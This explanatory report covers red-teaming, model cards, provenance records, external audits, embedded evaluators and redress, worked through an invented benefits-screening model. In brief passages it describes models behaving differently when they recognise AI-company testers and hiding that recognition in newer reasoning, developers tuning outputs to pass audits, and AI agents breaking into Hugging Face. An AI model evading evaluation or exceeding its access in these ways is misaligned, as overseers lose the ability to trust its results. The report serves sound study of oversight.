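# How red-teaming, model cards, provenance records, external audits and redress systems expose the harms of AI to others

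## Harms that fall on outsiders, and the practices meant to expose them

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can harm people who neither build nor buy them. A faulty face-recognition match can send police to the wrong home, and a screening model can cause a family to lose its welfare benefits, although nobody asked the suspect or the family whether to use the system. Developers, governments and researchers rely on five practices to expose such harms: red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail), model cards (short documents that state what a model is for and how well it performs), provenance records (records of where data, models and content came from), external audits (examinations by independent outsiders), and redress systems (channels for complaint and remedy).

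### A cost outside the accounts

Economists call this kind of harm a negative externality, a cost that an activity imposes on people outside the decision or sale that caused it. Helbling (2017), in *Externalities*, an explainer for the International Monetary Fund, gives the textbook case of a polluter who weighs its own costs and profits but ignores other people's medical bills and the business that local tourism loses. The polluter produces too much because others bear part of the cost. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, apply the idea to AI, with examples that range from higher electricity bills near data centres to discrimination in hiring and lending. They argue that, in cases of discrimination, firms gain from automated decisions while the groups that suffer the errors bear costs that market prices don't reflect.

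In an invented example, a public agency buys a model to screen 20,000 benefit claims and saves $500,000 in administrative costs. The model wrongly rejects 400 eligible claimants, who lose $3,000 each. Their combined loss is $1.2 million, which is $700,000 more than the agency saved, but it never appears in the agency's accounts. Where the $3,000 consists of benefits the agency should have paid, the mistake is recorded as lower spending. An economist would class that part as a transfer from claimants to the agency rather than a loss to society as a whole. Although the claimants deal with the agency, they are outsiders because they had no say in the choice of model and no part in the sale between developer and agency.

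*Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) recounts how a Dutch childcare-benefits algorithm falsely accused more than 20,000 families of fraud, which led the government to resign in 2021. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) counts 30 cases involving government benefits, including Australia's Robodebt scheme and MiDAS, Michigan's unemployment-benefit system.

Economists have proposed two classic remedies for such harms. In 1920, Arthur Pigou proposed that governments tax an activity by the amount of harm it does to others. A charge of $3,000 for each wrongful rejection would cost the agency $1.2 million, and the model would pay for itself only if it made 166 such errors or fewer. In 1960, Ronald Coase argued that the affected parties could sometimes bargain their way to a settlement, but Helbling notes that this requires clear property rights, low bargaining costs, and no uncertainty or hidden information. The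 400 claimants do not know one another and may not know that a model handled their claims. Both remedies also require someone to measure the loss and trace it to whoever caused it, which nobody in the example has yet done. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that no rule can make an actor bear the cost of a harm until someone has connected the harm to that actor.

### Why developers and deployers may miss it

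AI systems often hurt people who are not the developer's customers. In the example, the customer is the agency, which will complain if the software is slow. A rejected claimant will complain to the agency, if at all, so the developer may never hear of it. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) coded 499 publicly reported incidents involving systems that generate text, images, audio or video, and found that most harmed people who had not interacted with the system. These people can seek recourse only through slow, indirect routes such as lawsuits, so developers have little incentive to test for harms to them.

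It is less clear how far this holds for AI in general. Li and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier analysis of 639 incidents across all types of AI, in which Velázquez and colleagues found that the vast majority harmed the person directly interacting with the system. Li and colleagues favor the explanation that generative AI differs in kind from other AI, since malicious use, much of it deepfakes, contributed to 198 of their incidents. Differences in classification may also explain some of the gap. Velázquez and colleagues used language models to classify the reports, while Li and colleagues read them by hand, and a benefits claimant could plausibly count as a participant under one scheme and a bystander under the other. The overall share of AI harm that falls on outsiders therefore remains uncertain, but there is little doubt that many such cases exist.

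Harm can also be too rare or too slow to notice. The agency's model wrongly rejects one claim in fifty, and a caseworker who handles a few refusals a week cannot see a pattern. The debt or eviction that follows a refusal may come months later and be recorded by another office. Faivre and Cen note that individual cases of discrimination are hard to observe, quantify or link to a specific system. Public databases of AI incidents do not fill this gap. The two that Li and colleagues used define an incident as a single event, so they seldom include harms that build up over months or years.

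Checking also costs money. The agency saves $25 a claim, so a manual second check of every file would wipe out the saving if each check cost more than that. Checking a sample would be cheaper, but the findings would be unwelcome. *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a 2025 report by Pratt and Tanjaya for the non-profit Partnership on AI, lists fear of legal and market scrutiny among the reasons companies share little about what their models do after release. Office routines may matter as much as fear. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute draws on the legal scholar Kenneth Bamberger, who argued that the routines firms develop for efficiency can filter out the information about risk that regulators seek.

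### From notice to action

To surface a harm is to make it known to someone able to act on it. To prevent it is a different matter, and between the first sign of trouble and a remedy four steps must all succeed:

1. Someone notices the harm.
2. Someone records it.
3. The record reaches a person able to act.
4. That person acts.

At the benefits agency, a claimant or a welfare adviser would have to see that a refusal was wrong. An appeals clerk would have to log it as a model error rather than one of 400 unrelated slips. The log would have to reach a manager with the power to suspend the model or a developer able to correct it, and that person would then have to act.

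*Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) similarly models accountability as a chain of states with a probability attached to each transition. The chain starts when a person hands a task to an AI system. A forum (any body entitled to question those responsible for the system) then asks for an explanation, receives a response, debates it, passes judgment and imposes a sanction, after which the system changes. Losses at each step compound. If, purely for illustration, four in five cases survived each of the four steps, about 41% (0.8⁴) would survive them all, and about 164 of the 400 wrongful refusals would end in action.

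The last step can fail even when the harm is public knowledge. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) traced 43 disputes over AI systems and found that institutions commonly responded by denying harm or responsibility, withholding information, or delaying. In Idaho, people on Medicaid, the American public health programme for those with low incomes, challenged a formula that had cut their budgets. The state called the formula a trade secret. The claimants won a court-mandated replacement in 2017, but in 2026 the state had still not fully put it in place. Other disputes ended quickly. In 2020, British students challenged an algorithm that graded their A-level exams and forced its withdrawal the same year. Pi and colleagues think such disputes were resolved fast because the harm was immediate and easy to pin on one institution, and there was a cheap alternative.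 The 400 claimants could show a tangible loss, but they would first have to discover that they had a common cause. The 43 cases all drew public attention, so they cannot show how often quieter complaints succeed.

Harm can sometimes be prevented without being exposed. If a caseworker had to confirm every refusal, some of the 400 would keep their benefits even if nobody learned that the model was at fault. The Knight Institute's essay distinguishes hazards, which are possible future harms, from harms that have already happened. Practices used before release can find only hazards, unless a pilot exposes real people to the system.

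### The five practices

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm in order to find its weaknesses. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to a Prussian war game of 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. In Cold War simulations, the American military used red for the Soviet Union, and in the 1980s the US National Security Agency set up red teams to test the security of classified systems. AI red-teaming became widely known in 2023, when the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest such exercise up to then. Red-teaming belongs mainly before release, though it can continue afterwards. Majumdar and colleagues object that most AI red teams attack only the model and neglect the organisation and people around it, and that the exercise is only for show if nobody tracks and fixes the problems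 it finds. A red team at the benefits agency might submit made-up claims with unusual work histories, but it would also need to examine what happens to claimants after a refusal.

A model card is a short structured document, one or two pages in the original proposal, that states a model's intended uses, test results and limits. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed it after a series of errors that came to light only when people affected by models already in use spoke up. Joy Buolamwini, for example, found that commercial face-recognition systems failed to detect her face, and later showed with colleagues that such systems made more errors on darker-skinned women. The proposal therefore centred on having developers report results for each group instead of one average. Developers publish cards at release, and for large models they often issue a longer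 system card that also covers safeguards. Mitchell and colleagues hoped that buyers would compare cards, which would reward developers for candour, and that people affected by a model would use them to seek remedies. Developers get that reward only if buyers care about outsiders, and an agency that looks only at its own savings has no reason to prefer the model with fewer wrongful refusals.

A provenance record shows where training data, a model or a piece of content came from and how it changed. For data, *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) was an influential starting point. It borrowed the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet listing its characteristics and recommended uses. A datasheet for a dataset explains why and how someone collected it, what it contains and what uses it suits. Other records track a system's output, for instance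 through watermarks, or log the steps by which an automated system reached and carried out a decision. Record-keeping has to start before release, since details of collection are hard to reconstruct later, but much of its value comes after something has gone wrong. If the agency's model learned from old decisions that were unfair to seasonal workers, a provenance record could lead an investigator back to those decisions.

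An external audit is an examination of a system or company against stated criteria by people independent of the developer. It descends from the housing tests of the 1970s, in which social scientists, advocates and community organisers sent real people to look for homes and measured whether race changed their treatment. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021), which describes these tests, warns that later field experiments drifted away from the communities that suffer discrimination. Audits can take place before, during or after deployment. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) reserves the word "external" for auditors with no contract with the company, and counts a firm that the company hires as internal. Wider usage also includes hired firms, among them those working under an auditee-pays model, in which the audited company chooses and pays its auditor. Auditors with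 no contract have more freedom to choose a target but usually struggle to get access. Neither kind of audit necessarily leads to accountability, a step that *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024) calls "far from a given reality".

A redress system lets people report a harm, contest a decision and obtain a remedy. Some forms of redress, such as courts and benefit appeals, are much older than AI. For companies, a standard reference is the United Nations' 2011 Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. The commentary on principle 29, as reproduced by Global NAPs, describes grievance mechanisms that affected individuals and communities can use directly, and that are meant to help identify harm as well as repair it. In practice, these mechanisms may be weak. Pratt and Tanjaya found that model providers offer feedback forms but disclose little about any response or redress. According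 to *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), agencies in North Carolina have a duty to notify benefits claimants, but claimants cannot enforce that duty, although they can still use the ordinary appeal.

Redress mostly works after release, because it needs someone with a grievance. But Shift, a non-profit that works on the UN principles, describes grievance channels as potential early warning systems. If the agency first tried its model on 1,000 claims, the same error rate would produce about 20 wrongful refusals, and prompt appeals could expose them before the model processed the other 19,000 claims. Successful appeals can also supply test cases for the model's next version. Reviews that include affected communities can catch some errors even earlier, since a welfare adviser may recognise a bad rule on sight.

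### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence can help show whether these practices work, and each has different uses and limits. Theory can establish how much a clean test result or an auditor's opinion could prove, at most, under given assumptions. Controlled experiments can isolate the effect of a single change, such as who pays the auditor, but usually in a setting much simpler than a benefits office. Studies of published records show what developers disclose and omit, but seldom whether anyone used the information. Audits of systems in use come closest to measuring the harm itself, but they are scarce. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), which audits a public employment agency using five years of real decisions, notes that few deployed public-sector systems have been independently evaluated. Complaints and court cases can document what happened to particular people, but they are a poor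 guide to how often harm occurs. Li and colleagues caution that, for the incidents they studied, the public may report a striking deepfake far more readily than a fault in data collection. Interviews with practitioners and affected people can explain why a particular warning went no further, but not how often this happens.

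## How a red-team exercise and an external audit are carried out

A red team and an external auditor may run the same tests on a model, but the red team can look wherever it expects to find failures, while the auditor has to work through criteria set in advance. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier warning from security research that red-teaming "is not an audit" and that people who treat it as one may share less about possible weaknesses.

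### Planning a red-team exercise

Feffer and colleagues examined six early exercises on systems including Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. Some companies ran a single round, while others used each round to choose targets for the next. The researchers found no agreement on what red-teaming covers or how to judge its success, so they drew up a list of questions for organisers to answer before, during and after an exercise. By October 2026 organisers could also follow the *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) from OWASP, a non-profit that issues guidance on software security. The manual divides the work into eight phases: planning, reconnaissance (gathering information about the system), attack surface mapping (listing the points where someone could interfere with it), exploitation, persistence (seeing whether an attack's effects last), impact assessment,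 reporting and remediation.

These terms come from computer security, where the concern is an attacker breaking in. At the benefits agency, the people at risk are honest applicants. A team that thought only about attackers could spend weeks on fraudsters who trick the model into paying, and never test whether it refuses eligible claimants. The agency's plan should therefore begin with the harm and the people who would suffer it. Feffer and colleagues ask organisers to state a threat model (an account of what could go wrong and how) and to decide in advance how much risk they will accept. The agency might test whether the model refuses eligible seasonal workers because their income arrives in bursts. It might also decide to hold back the model if the refusal rate for these workers is more than two percentage points higher than for comparable people with year-round jobs. Setting that limit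 before the test makes a bad result harder to explain away.

The choice of testers affects what the team finds. Feffer and colleagues ask who is in the team and who is left out, how many members come from outside the organisation, what blind spots they may share and what they gain by taking part. A developer's engineers know the software but may not know that a fruit picker can earn most of a year's income in ten weeks. The agency could add two caseworkers, a welfare adviser and someone who has claimed benefits between seasonal jobs, and it should pay those who are not on its staff.

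Testers also need access to the right version of the system. In the six early exercises, most testers used an application programming interface (API), which sends inputs to a model and returns its outputs, although some experts got versions without safety guardrails. The agency should supply a test copy of the exact version it plans to use, with the same cut-off score for refusals, and keep that copy separate from live payments so that no real household loses money during a test.

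Broad instructions work poorly with short deadlines. In the early exercises, companies often asked testers only for "harmful" behaviour, hoping they would try many kinds. But in one Anthropic exercise, some testers who were short of time kept producing the same kind of harm because it was easy. The agency could allow two weeks, require a set number of claims for each of several work patterns (farm work, tourism, school-term jobs) and keep the last two days for the testers' own ideas.

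Suppose the team writes 300 pairs of claims. Both claimants in each pair are eligible and have the same yearly income, but one earns it all year round and the other in a single season. Two caseworkers, who do not see the model's answers, confirm that every claim should be approved. The model refuses 27 of the seasonal claims and three of the others. The attack success rate, which is the share of red-team attempts judged to have produced the harmful behaviour sought, is therefore 9% for seasonal workers, compared with a refusal rate of 1% for the others. The gap of eight points is well over the limit. Because the testers deliberately picked hard cases, the 9% does not show how often real seasonal workers would be wrongly refused. Scoring a chatbot is usually harder, because there may be no rulebook that defines which answers are harmful, so human raters or another model must decide.

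The team's report should describe each failure in enough detail for the developer to reproduce it. Feffer and colleagues also ask who will see the report, and why the organisers are withholding or delaying any part of it. Specific examples of harmful behaviour were public in only three of the six cases they examined. Anthropic released all 38,961 attacks from one exercise, but kept the details of a national security exercise confidential.

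A plan should also say who will repair the faults, how the repair will be checked, and who is responsible if it fails. If the developer retrains the model on the 27 refused claims, the model may learn little beyond approving those claims, so the agency should rerun the old pairs and then try 300 new ones. Suppose refusals of seasonal workers fall from 27 to three on the old pairs, but the model still refuses 15 on the new ones, while the comparison group stays at three. The gap of four percentage points on the new pairs exceeds the agency's limit, so the model goes back to the developer.

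### Manual, automated and public exercises

The 300 pairs are a manual exercise, which means people write each test themselves. Experts chosen by a company for this work tend to have few limits on time or computing power, and Feffer and colleagues found that they explored harms in more detail than crowds did. But experts focus on what they know, so a team of security specialists may never consider fruit pickers.

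Public exercises recruit people through crowdwork platforms or at live events such as DEF CON. Sessions are short and participants usually have only API access, so harms that take patience to produce may go untested. The agency could still learn something by inviting claimants to a community centre for an afternoon to enter altered versions of their own work histories. They wouldn't need to know anything about AI to recognise a refusal that made no sense.

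In an automated exercise, one language model writes attacks on another (or on itself), and a classifier, a program that sorts outputs into categories, flags the harmful replies. The number of tests is then limited mainly by computing power rather than by testers' patience. But the classifiers in the early exercises were trained on existing datasets that covered only certain kinds of offensive reply, so thousands of tests could miss every other kind. The benefits agency could generate 50,000 claims by changing one detail at a time, but it would need a second program to detect wrongful refusals. If that program misapplied the rules on irregular income in the same way as the model, it would mark the resulting refusals as correct. Automation may be most useful here for testing variations on failures that people have already found.

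### The stages of an external audit

An audit starts with its criteria, which for the agency might be the legal rules on eligibility, a limit on the difference in wrongful refusals between groups, and a duty to explain refusals and hear appeals. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out how such audits should work at the companies that build the most advanced general-purpose models. It recommends that auditors check a company's own safety claims and judge its practices against regulation and industry best practice. Auditors should be able to choose their own measures, because a company could otherwise pick one it is sure to pass. For example, if the 400 wrongful refusals were the model's only mistakes in 20,000 claims, the agency could truthfully advertise 98% accuracy.

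An audit can be just as misleading if its scope is too narrow. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor examines one component and draws conclusions about the whole. They want audits to examine an organisation's computer systems, hardware and management. They also want audits to cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour (including errors that harm third parties), information security and wider social effects such as addiction to AI. At the benefits agency, an auditor who tested only the model would miss a caseworker who approves every refusal without reading the file, or an appeals office with a six-month backlog.

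Auditors then gather evidence from tests, records and interviews. Suppose the model refused 3,000 claims, including the 400 it should have approved. A random sample of 300 from all 20,000 claims would contain about six wrongful refusals, too few to reveal much of a pattern. A random sample of 300 from the refusals alone would contain about 40. However, the auditor needs the agency's decision records to draw that second sample, and someone must reassess each of the 300 claims.

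Before publication, the company gets a chance to correct mistakes. Brundage and colleagues would limit these corrections to factual errors, so that the review does not become a negotiation over the conclusions. If the auditor's draft lists 44 wrongful refusals and the agency shows that four of those claimants never sent a required document, the auditor should remove the four. The remaining 40 out of 300 suggest about 400 wrongful refusals overall. If the agency also objects that a passage on seasonal workers will alarm the public, the auditor should keep it, because the agency has not shown that the passage is wrong.

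The published report should state the audit's scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. Brundage and colleagues accept that the public may get only a summary or redacted version, while directors, executives and sometimes regulators read the full report. The benefits auditor would have good reason to remove claimants' details and the signals the agency uses to detect fraud, but no good reason to remove the error rate.

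An audit can go out of date within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their systems. Brundage and colleagues want each report to state the conditions under which its findings hold. They also want automatic monitoring between audits and a new review after a major release or a serious incident. If the developer retrained the benefits model, the old audit would no longer apply. Follow-up also has to include the claimants. The audit has identified 40 people whom the model wrongly refused, and about 360 others are among the 2,700 refusals that nobody has reopened. The auditor can recommend reopening those refusals, but the agency would normally have to agree.

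All this assumes that the auditor is willing to displease the company being audited. Brundage and colleagues propose new ways of paying auditors, disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms that stop companies shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditing and industry jobs.

### What different kinds of access reveal

How much an auditor can find depends on what the company lets the auditor see. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish several kinds of access:

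| Access | What the auditor receives | What the auditor could do at the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The ability to send inputs and observe outputs | Submit invented claims and count the refusals |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an output | See how close each approved claim came to refusal |
| White-box | The whole model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the ability to train it further | Trace which details of a claim pushed the model towards refusal |
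| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documentation, details of deployment and the developer's own test results | Discover that the model learned from old decisions that were unfair to seasonal workers |

Outside-the-box access, such as access to documentation, is separate from white-box access to a model's weights, not a level above it. An auditor may have all the weights without knowing where the training data came from, or may have read all the documentation without ever running the model.

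Casper and colleagues wrote that, as far as the public knew in January 2024, outside auditors of leading proprietary systems had worked mostly with black-box access, plus limited background such as model cards. They give several reasons why this is too little. Auditors can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, so they can easily miss rare failures. They cannot tell from outputs alone whether a good answer came from the model or from a filter around it. A system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its underlying reasoning remains biased, and a developer who knows the tests can adjust the model's answers to pass them without fixing the flaw. Black-box results also give developers little guidance on repairs beyond training on the failed examples. The agency's developer did this and ended up with a model that passed the old test and failed the new one.

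Language models may also answer differently depending on who is testing them. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports an August 2026 experiment by Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, that kept the tasks the same and changed only who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but models answered more cautiously when the person appeared to be AI company staff. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person, but newer models' reasoning no longer does. An auditor who sees only the answers would have trouble detecting such recognition.

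Companies worry that giving auditors deeper access will expose their secrets. Casper and colleagues answer that an auditor can run any analysis on a model through a controlled interface without being able to copy it, which they call "de facto white-box" access. Secure rooms and legal agreements offer further protection. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators also need to keep their test questions private to keep the test useful. If the benefits auditor ran 300 invented claims on the developer's own computers, the developer could keep a copy and train the next version on them.

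### Assurance levels and audit cards

Two audits can reach the same conclusion even though one took much more on trust than the other. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this difference.

- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can speak mainly about a particular system. The proposal makes this the baseline for all frontier developers, meaning those whose models are no more than a year behind the best.
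- **AAL-2** gives auditors more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and considers risks across the whole company. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- **AAL-3** would take still less on trust, across the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks.
- **AAL-4** would allow auditors to rule out any deception by the company serious enough to change the result.

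Brundage and colleagues think that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, for technical and organisational reasons, and call for research and pilot projects to make them so. They designed the scale for frontier companies, but the same distinctions apply to a benefits model. At roughly AAL-1, an auditor would test the copy that the agency supplied and take the agency's word that this copy decides real claims. At roughly AAL-2, the auditor would compare the copy's answers with the decision logs and question the caseworkers. To rule out deception, the auditor would also need proof that nobody had altered the logs.

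Readers need more context about an evaluation than a single label can give. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short structured statement to accompany an evaluation, much as a model card accompanies a model. It records who the auditors were, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and whether anyone reviewed their work. Throughout the card, auditors must justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

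Staufer and colleagues then scored 20 reports on frontier systems, published between 2023 and 2025, from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive). The reports averaged 1.25 for describing what the evaluators had tested, but only 0.35 for access and 0.15 for the selection and payment of evaluators. Thirteen had nothing on access, and 17 had nothing on selection or payment. The scores measure disclosure, not test quality, so a careful evaluation with a thin report would score low. At the benefits agency, an audit card might disclose that the auditor saw 300 refusals but no training data. A welfare adviser reading it would know that the auditor could count the errors but had not examined their causes.

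### The dispute over embedded evaluators

Most external audits are temporary visits. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked every frontier AI company to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access, and committed Anthropic to doing so at once (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). The evaluators would check that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both finished models and how the company trains them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators would have little chance of noticing the wrongful refusals in the benefits example, because those happen at the agency, not at the company that built the model.

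The strongest reason for the plan is that a test of the finished model can come too late. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test just before release could not have caught that failure, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the most serious risks also depend on a company's internal procedures, which an outsider cannot test by sending questions to a model. Apollo evaluates AI systems and was preparing to become an embedded evaluator itself, so it has an interest in whether the plan is adopted.

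Amodei offered evaluators the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*), along with desks and access badges (Ough, 2026, *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?*). They could publish their key findings on risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's editorial control, and could say what access they had received or been refused. Anthropic would keep the right to redact information that was security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

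Two critics told Krywko that these terms would not protect the evaluators' independence. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at the University of Cambridge who has audited around 30 AI companies, expects evaluators who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff to befriend them and then find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Yet Chiodo argues that auditors need access to people above all, since a million documents can be as useless as none. It is hard to give them that access without some risk of friendship. Rotating the evaluators might help, although each new team would have to learn about the company from scratch.

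Both also distrust the right to redact. Chiodo thinks that a company that reserves this right in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards expects decisions about redaction to be political and commercial, whatever technical reasons the company gives. Amodei's ban on hiding bad news only partly addresses this objection, because a company could leave an unfavourable finding in place but remove the evidence for it as proprietary.

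There is some evidence that evaluators can work closely with Anthropic and still criticise it. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, reviewed the company's February 2026 argument that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company had not adequately supported that claim. But METR was an external reviewer using material that Anthropic had shared, so its review does not show how months of working inside the company would affect an evaluator's judgement.

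Other critics raised more basic problems. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questioned whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself at all. Amodei had, however, asked governments to require embedded evaluators at other companies, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) later included them in an outline for legislation. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thought that talk of auditing was premature because companies make few structured claims about safety that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. Even with access to a company, an evaluator who has no criteria is missing the first stage of an audit. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests that developers state specific safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or falsify them in public reports.

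Anthropic brought in the consulting firm Accenture in September and METR in October. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no agreed way to fund them. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in the field over five years. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) stated that evaluators should neither hold equity in the company they examine nor depend on it financially. Their financial independence will be hard to judge until the funding is settled.

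OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to match Anthropic's commitment. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the access fell short of Altman's pledge because each team would receive only what its assessment required. Apollo's six-person team is to spend four months inside OpenAI and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, and Apollo can explain how a redaction weakens its case. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the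 refusal. The team will have the access to people that Chiodo asked for, but OpenAI will influence how much of what they say becomes public.

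## How model cards, provenance records and redress systems work

Red teams and auditors examine a system at particular times. The rest of the time, buyers, regulators and the people affected depend on the developer's documentation and on how complaints are handled.

### The fields of a model card

The card that Mitchell and colleagues proposed has nine sections. *Model details* covers who built the model, which version it is, its licence and where to send questions. *Intended use* lists both the intended uses and the uses to avoid. *Factors* covers what could change how well the model works, including groups of people, equipment and surroundings. For example, a face detector may do worse with a different camera or in dim light. *Metrics* explains which measures of performance the developer chose and where it set any cut-off score. Separate sections describe the test data and the training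 data, and the last three contain the results, ethical considerations and caveats.

Developers are meant to list the factors they consider relevant alongside the ones they tested, and to explain any difference. In a sample card that Mitchell and colleagues wrote for a smile detector, skin type was a relevant factor, but the public collection of celebrity photos they used had no labels for it. The card therefore gives results only by age and gender, and lists skin type as a caveat. The tests could not measure the kind of error that Buolamwini had exposed, but readers can see from the card that skin type was not tested.

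In the results section, developers should report figures for each factor separately and then for combinations of factors. Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the need for combinations with a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors, in which Emma DeGraffenreid argued that the company discriminated against Black women. The company hired many white women as secretaries and many Black men for factory work, and the judges reasoned that because it hired many women and many Black people, it could not have discriminated against Black women.

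### How an average hides a harm

Suppose the developer tested the benefits model before selling it, using 20,000 old claims that caseworkers had decided again. The model made the same errors it would later make at the agency, refusing 3,000 claims, 400 of them wrongly. The other 2,600 refusals were correct, so the remaining 17,400 claimants were eligible.

| Eligible claimants | Number | Wrongly refused | Rate |
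|---|---|---|---|
| Year-round work, same address | 14,000 | 200 | 1.4% |
| Year-round work, moved in the past year | 2,000 | 40 | 2% |
| Seasonal work, same address | 1,000 | 60 | 6% |
| Seasonal work, moved in the past year | 400 | 100 | 25% |
| All | 17,400 | 400 | 2.3% |

The average rate of wrongful refusal is 2.3%, but it is one in four for seasonal workers who have recently moved. Reporting results for one factor at a time would hide much of this difference, because the rate is 11% for all seasonal workers and 6% for everyone who recently moved.

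Finer groups also contain fewer people, which makes the estimates less certain, so Mitchell and colleagues ask for confidence intervals. If 100 of 400 people are wrongly refused, the rate is 25% and the 95% interval runs from about 21% to 29%. If five of 20 people are wrongly refused, the rate is the same, but the interval runs from about 11% to 47%.

The choice of metric can hide a harm too. The 400 wrongful refusals are 2.3% of eligible claims (the false negative rate, if approval counts as the positive result) but 13% of all refusals (the false omission rate). An agency worried about its budget may care more about the opposite mistake, paying people who don't qualify. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that developers publish all the main error rates and explain which ones they tried hardest to reduce. This model fails a standard definition of fairness called equality of opportunity, which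 requires equal false negative rates across groups.

### A card for the benefits model

A short card for the model might look like this:

| Section | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model details | Benefits screener, version 2.1. Gives each claim a score from 0 to 100. Contact address for questions and reports of errors. |
| Intended use | Sorting claims for caseworkers. Unsuitable for refusing a claim without human review or for detecting fraud. |
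| Factors | Relevant: work pattern, recent change of address, disability, first language. Tested: work pattern and change of address only, because old files seldom mention the others. |
| Metrics | Share of eligible claims refused; share of refusals that were wrong. A score below 40 counts as a refusal. |
| Evaluation data | 20,000 past claims, decided afresh by two caseworkers who had not seen the original decisions. |
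| Training data | The agency's own decisions over eight years, with no check for mistakes. |
| Quantitative analyses | Wrongly refused: 2.3% of eligible claimants, 11% of seasonal workers, 6% of recent movers, 25% of seasonal workers who recently moved (95% interval 21–29%). Share of all refusals that were wrong: 13%. |
| Ethical considerations | A wrongful refusal can lead to debt or eviction. No claimants or welfare advisers have reviewed the model. |
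| Caveats and recommendations | Caseworkers should decide seasonal workers' claims without the model's score. Performance for disabled claimants is unknown. |

The test results depend on the evaluation data. If the developer had used the agency's original decisions as the answer key, the test would have marked many unfair refusals of seasonal workers as correct, and the 25% figure could have fallen to almost zero. If the agency lets the model refuse claims with no human review, a claimant's lawyer can point to the developer's warning against this in the intended-use entry.

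A card also goes out of date when the model changes. Mitchell and colleagues wrote a second sample card for a program that scores how "toxic" an online comment is, and compared the program's first and fifth versions. The first performed poorly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", while the fifth treated such terms much more evenly. A card for either version would mislead someone using the other. Mitchell and colleagues conceded that a card's reliability depends on the people who write it, and they doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards enough to prevent misleading ones.

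Model cards for generative models need more fields, because a chatbot can give different answers to the same question. *Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem* (2026) notes that model cards recommend reporting results by group but don't require it. Its proposed "Fairness Cards" would require developers to report these results, along with how often the model refuses to answer and how much results vary with its settings and with chance. Where possible, developers would use pairs of prompts that differ in a single detail, much as the red team did with its pairs of claims.

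### From model cards to system cards

Even an accurate model card leaves out the rest of the benefits process, such as the caseworkers and the program that reads the application form. In 2022, Procope, Cheema and colleagues at Meta proposed system cards in *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* to describe how such parts work together. At Meta, several models and some ordinary software together decide what a user sees. One model's output is often another's input, so a fault in one model can cause damage at a later one without appearing on the later model's card.

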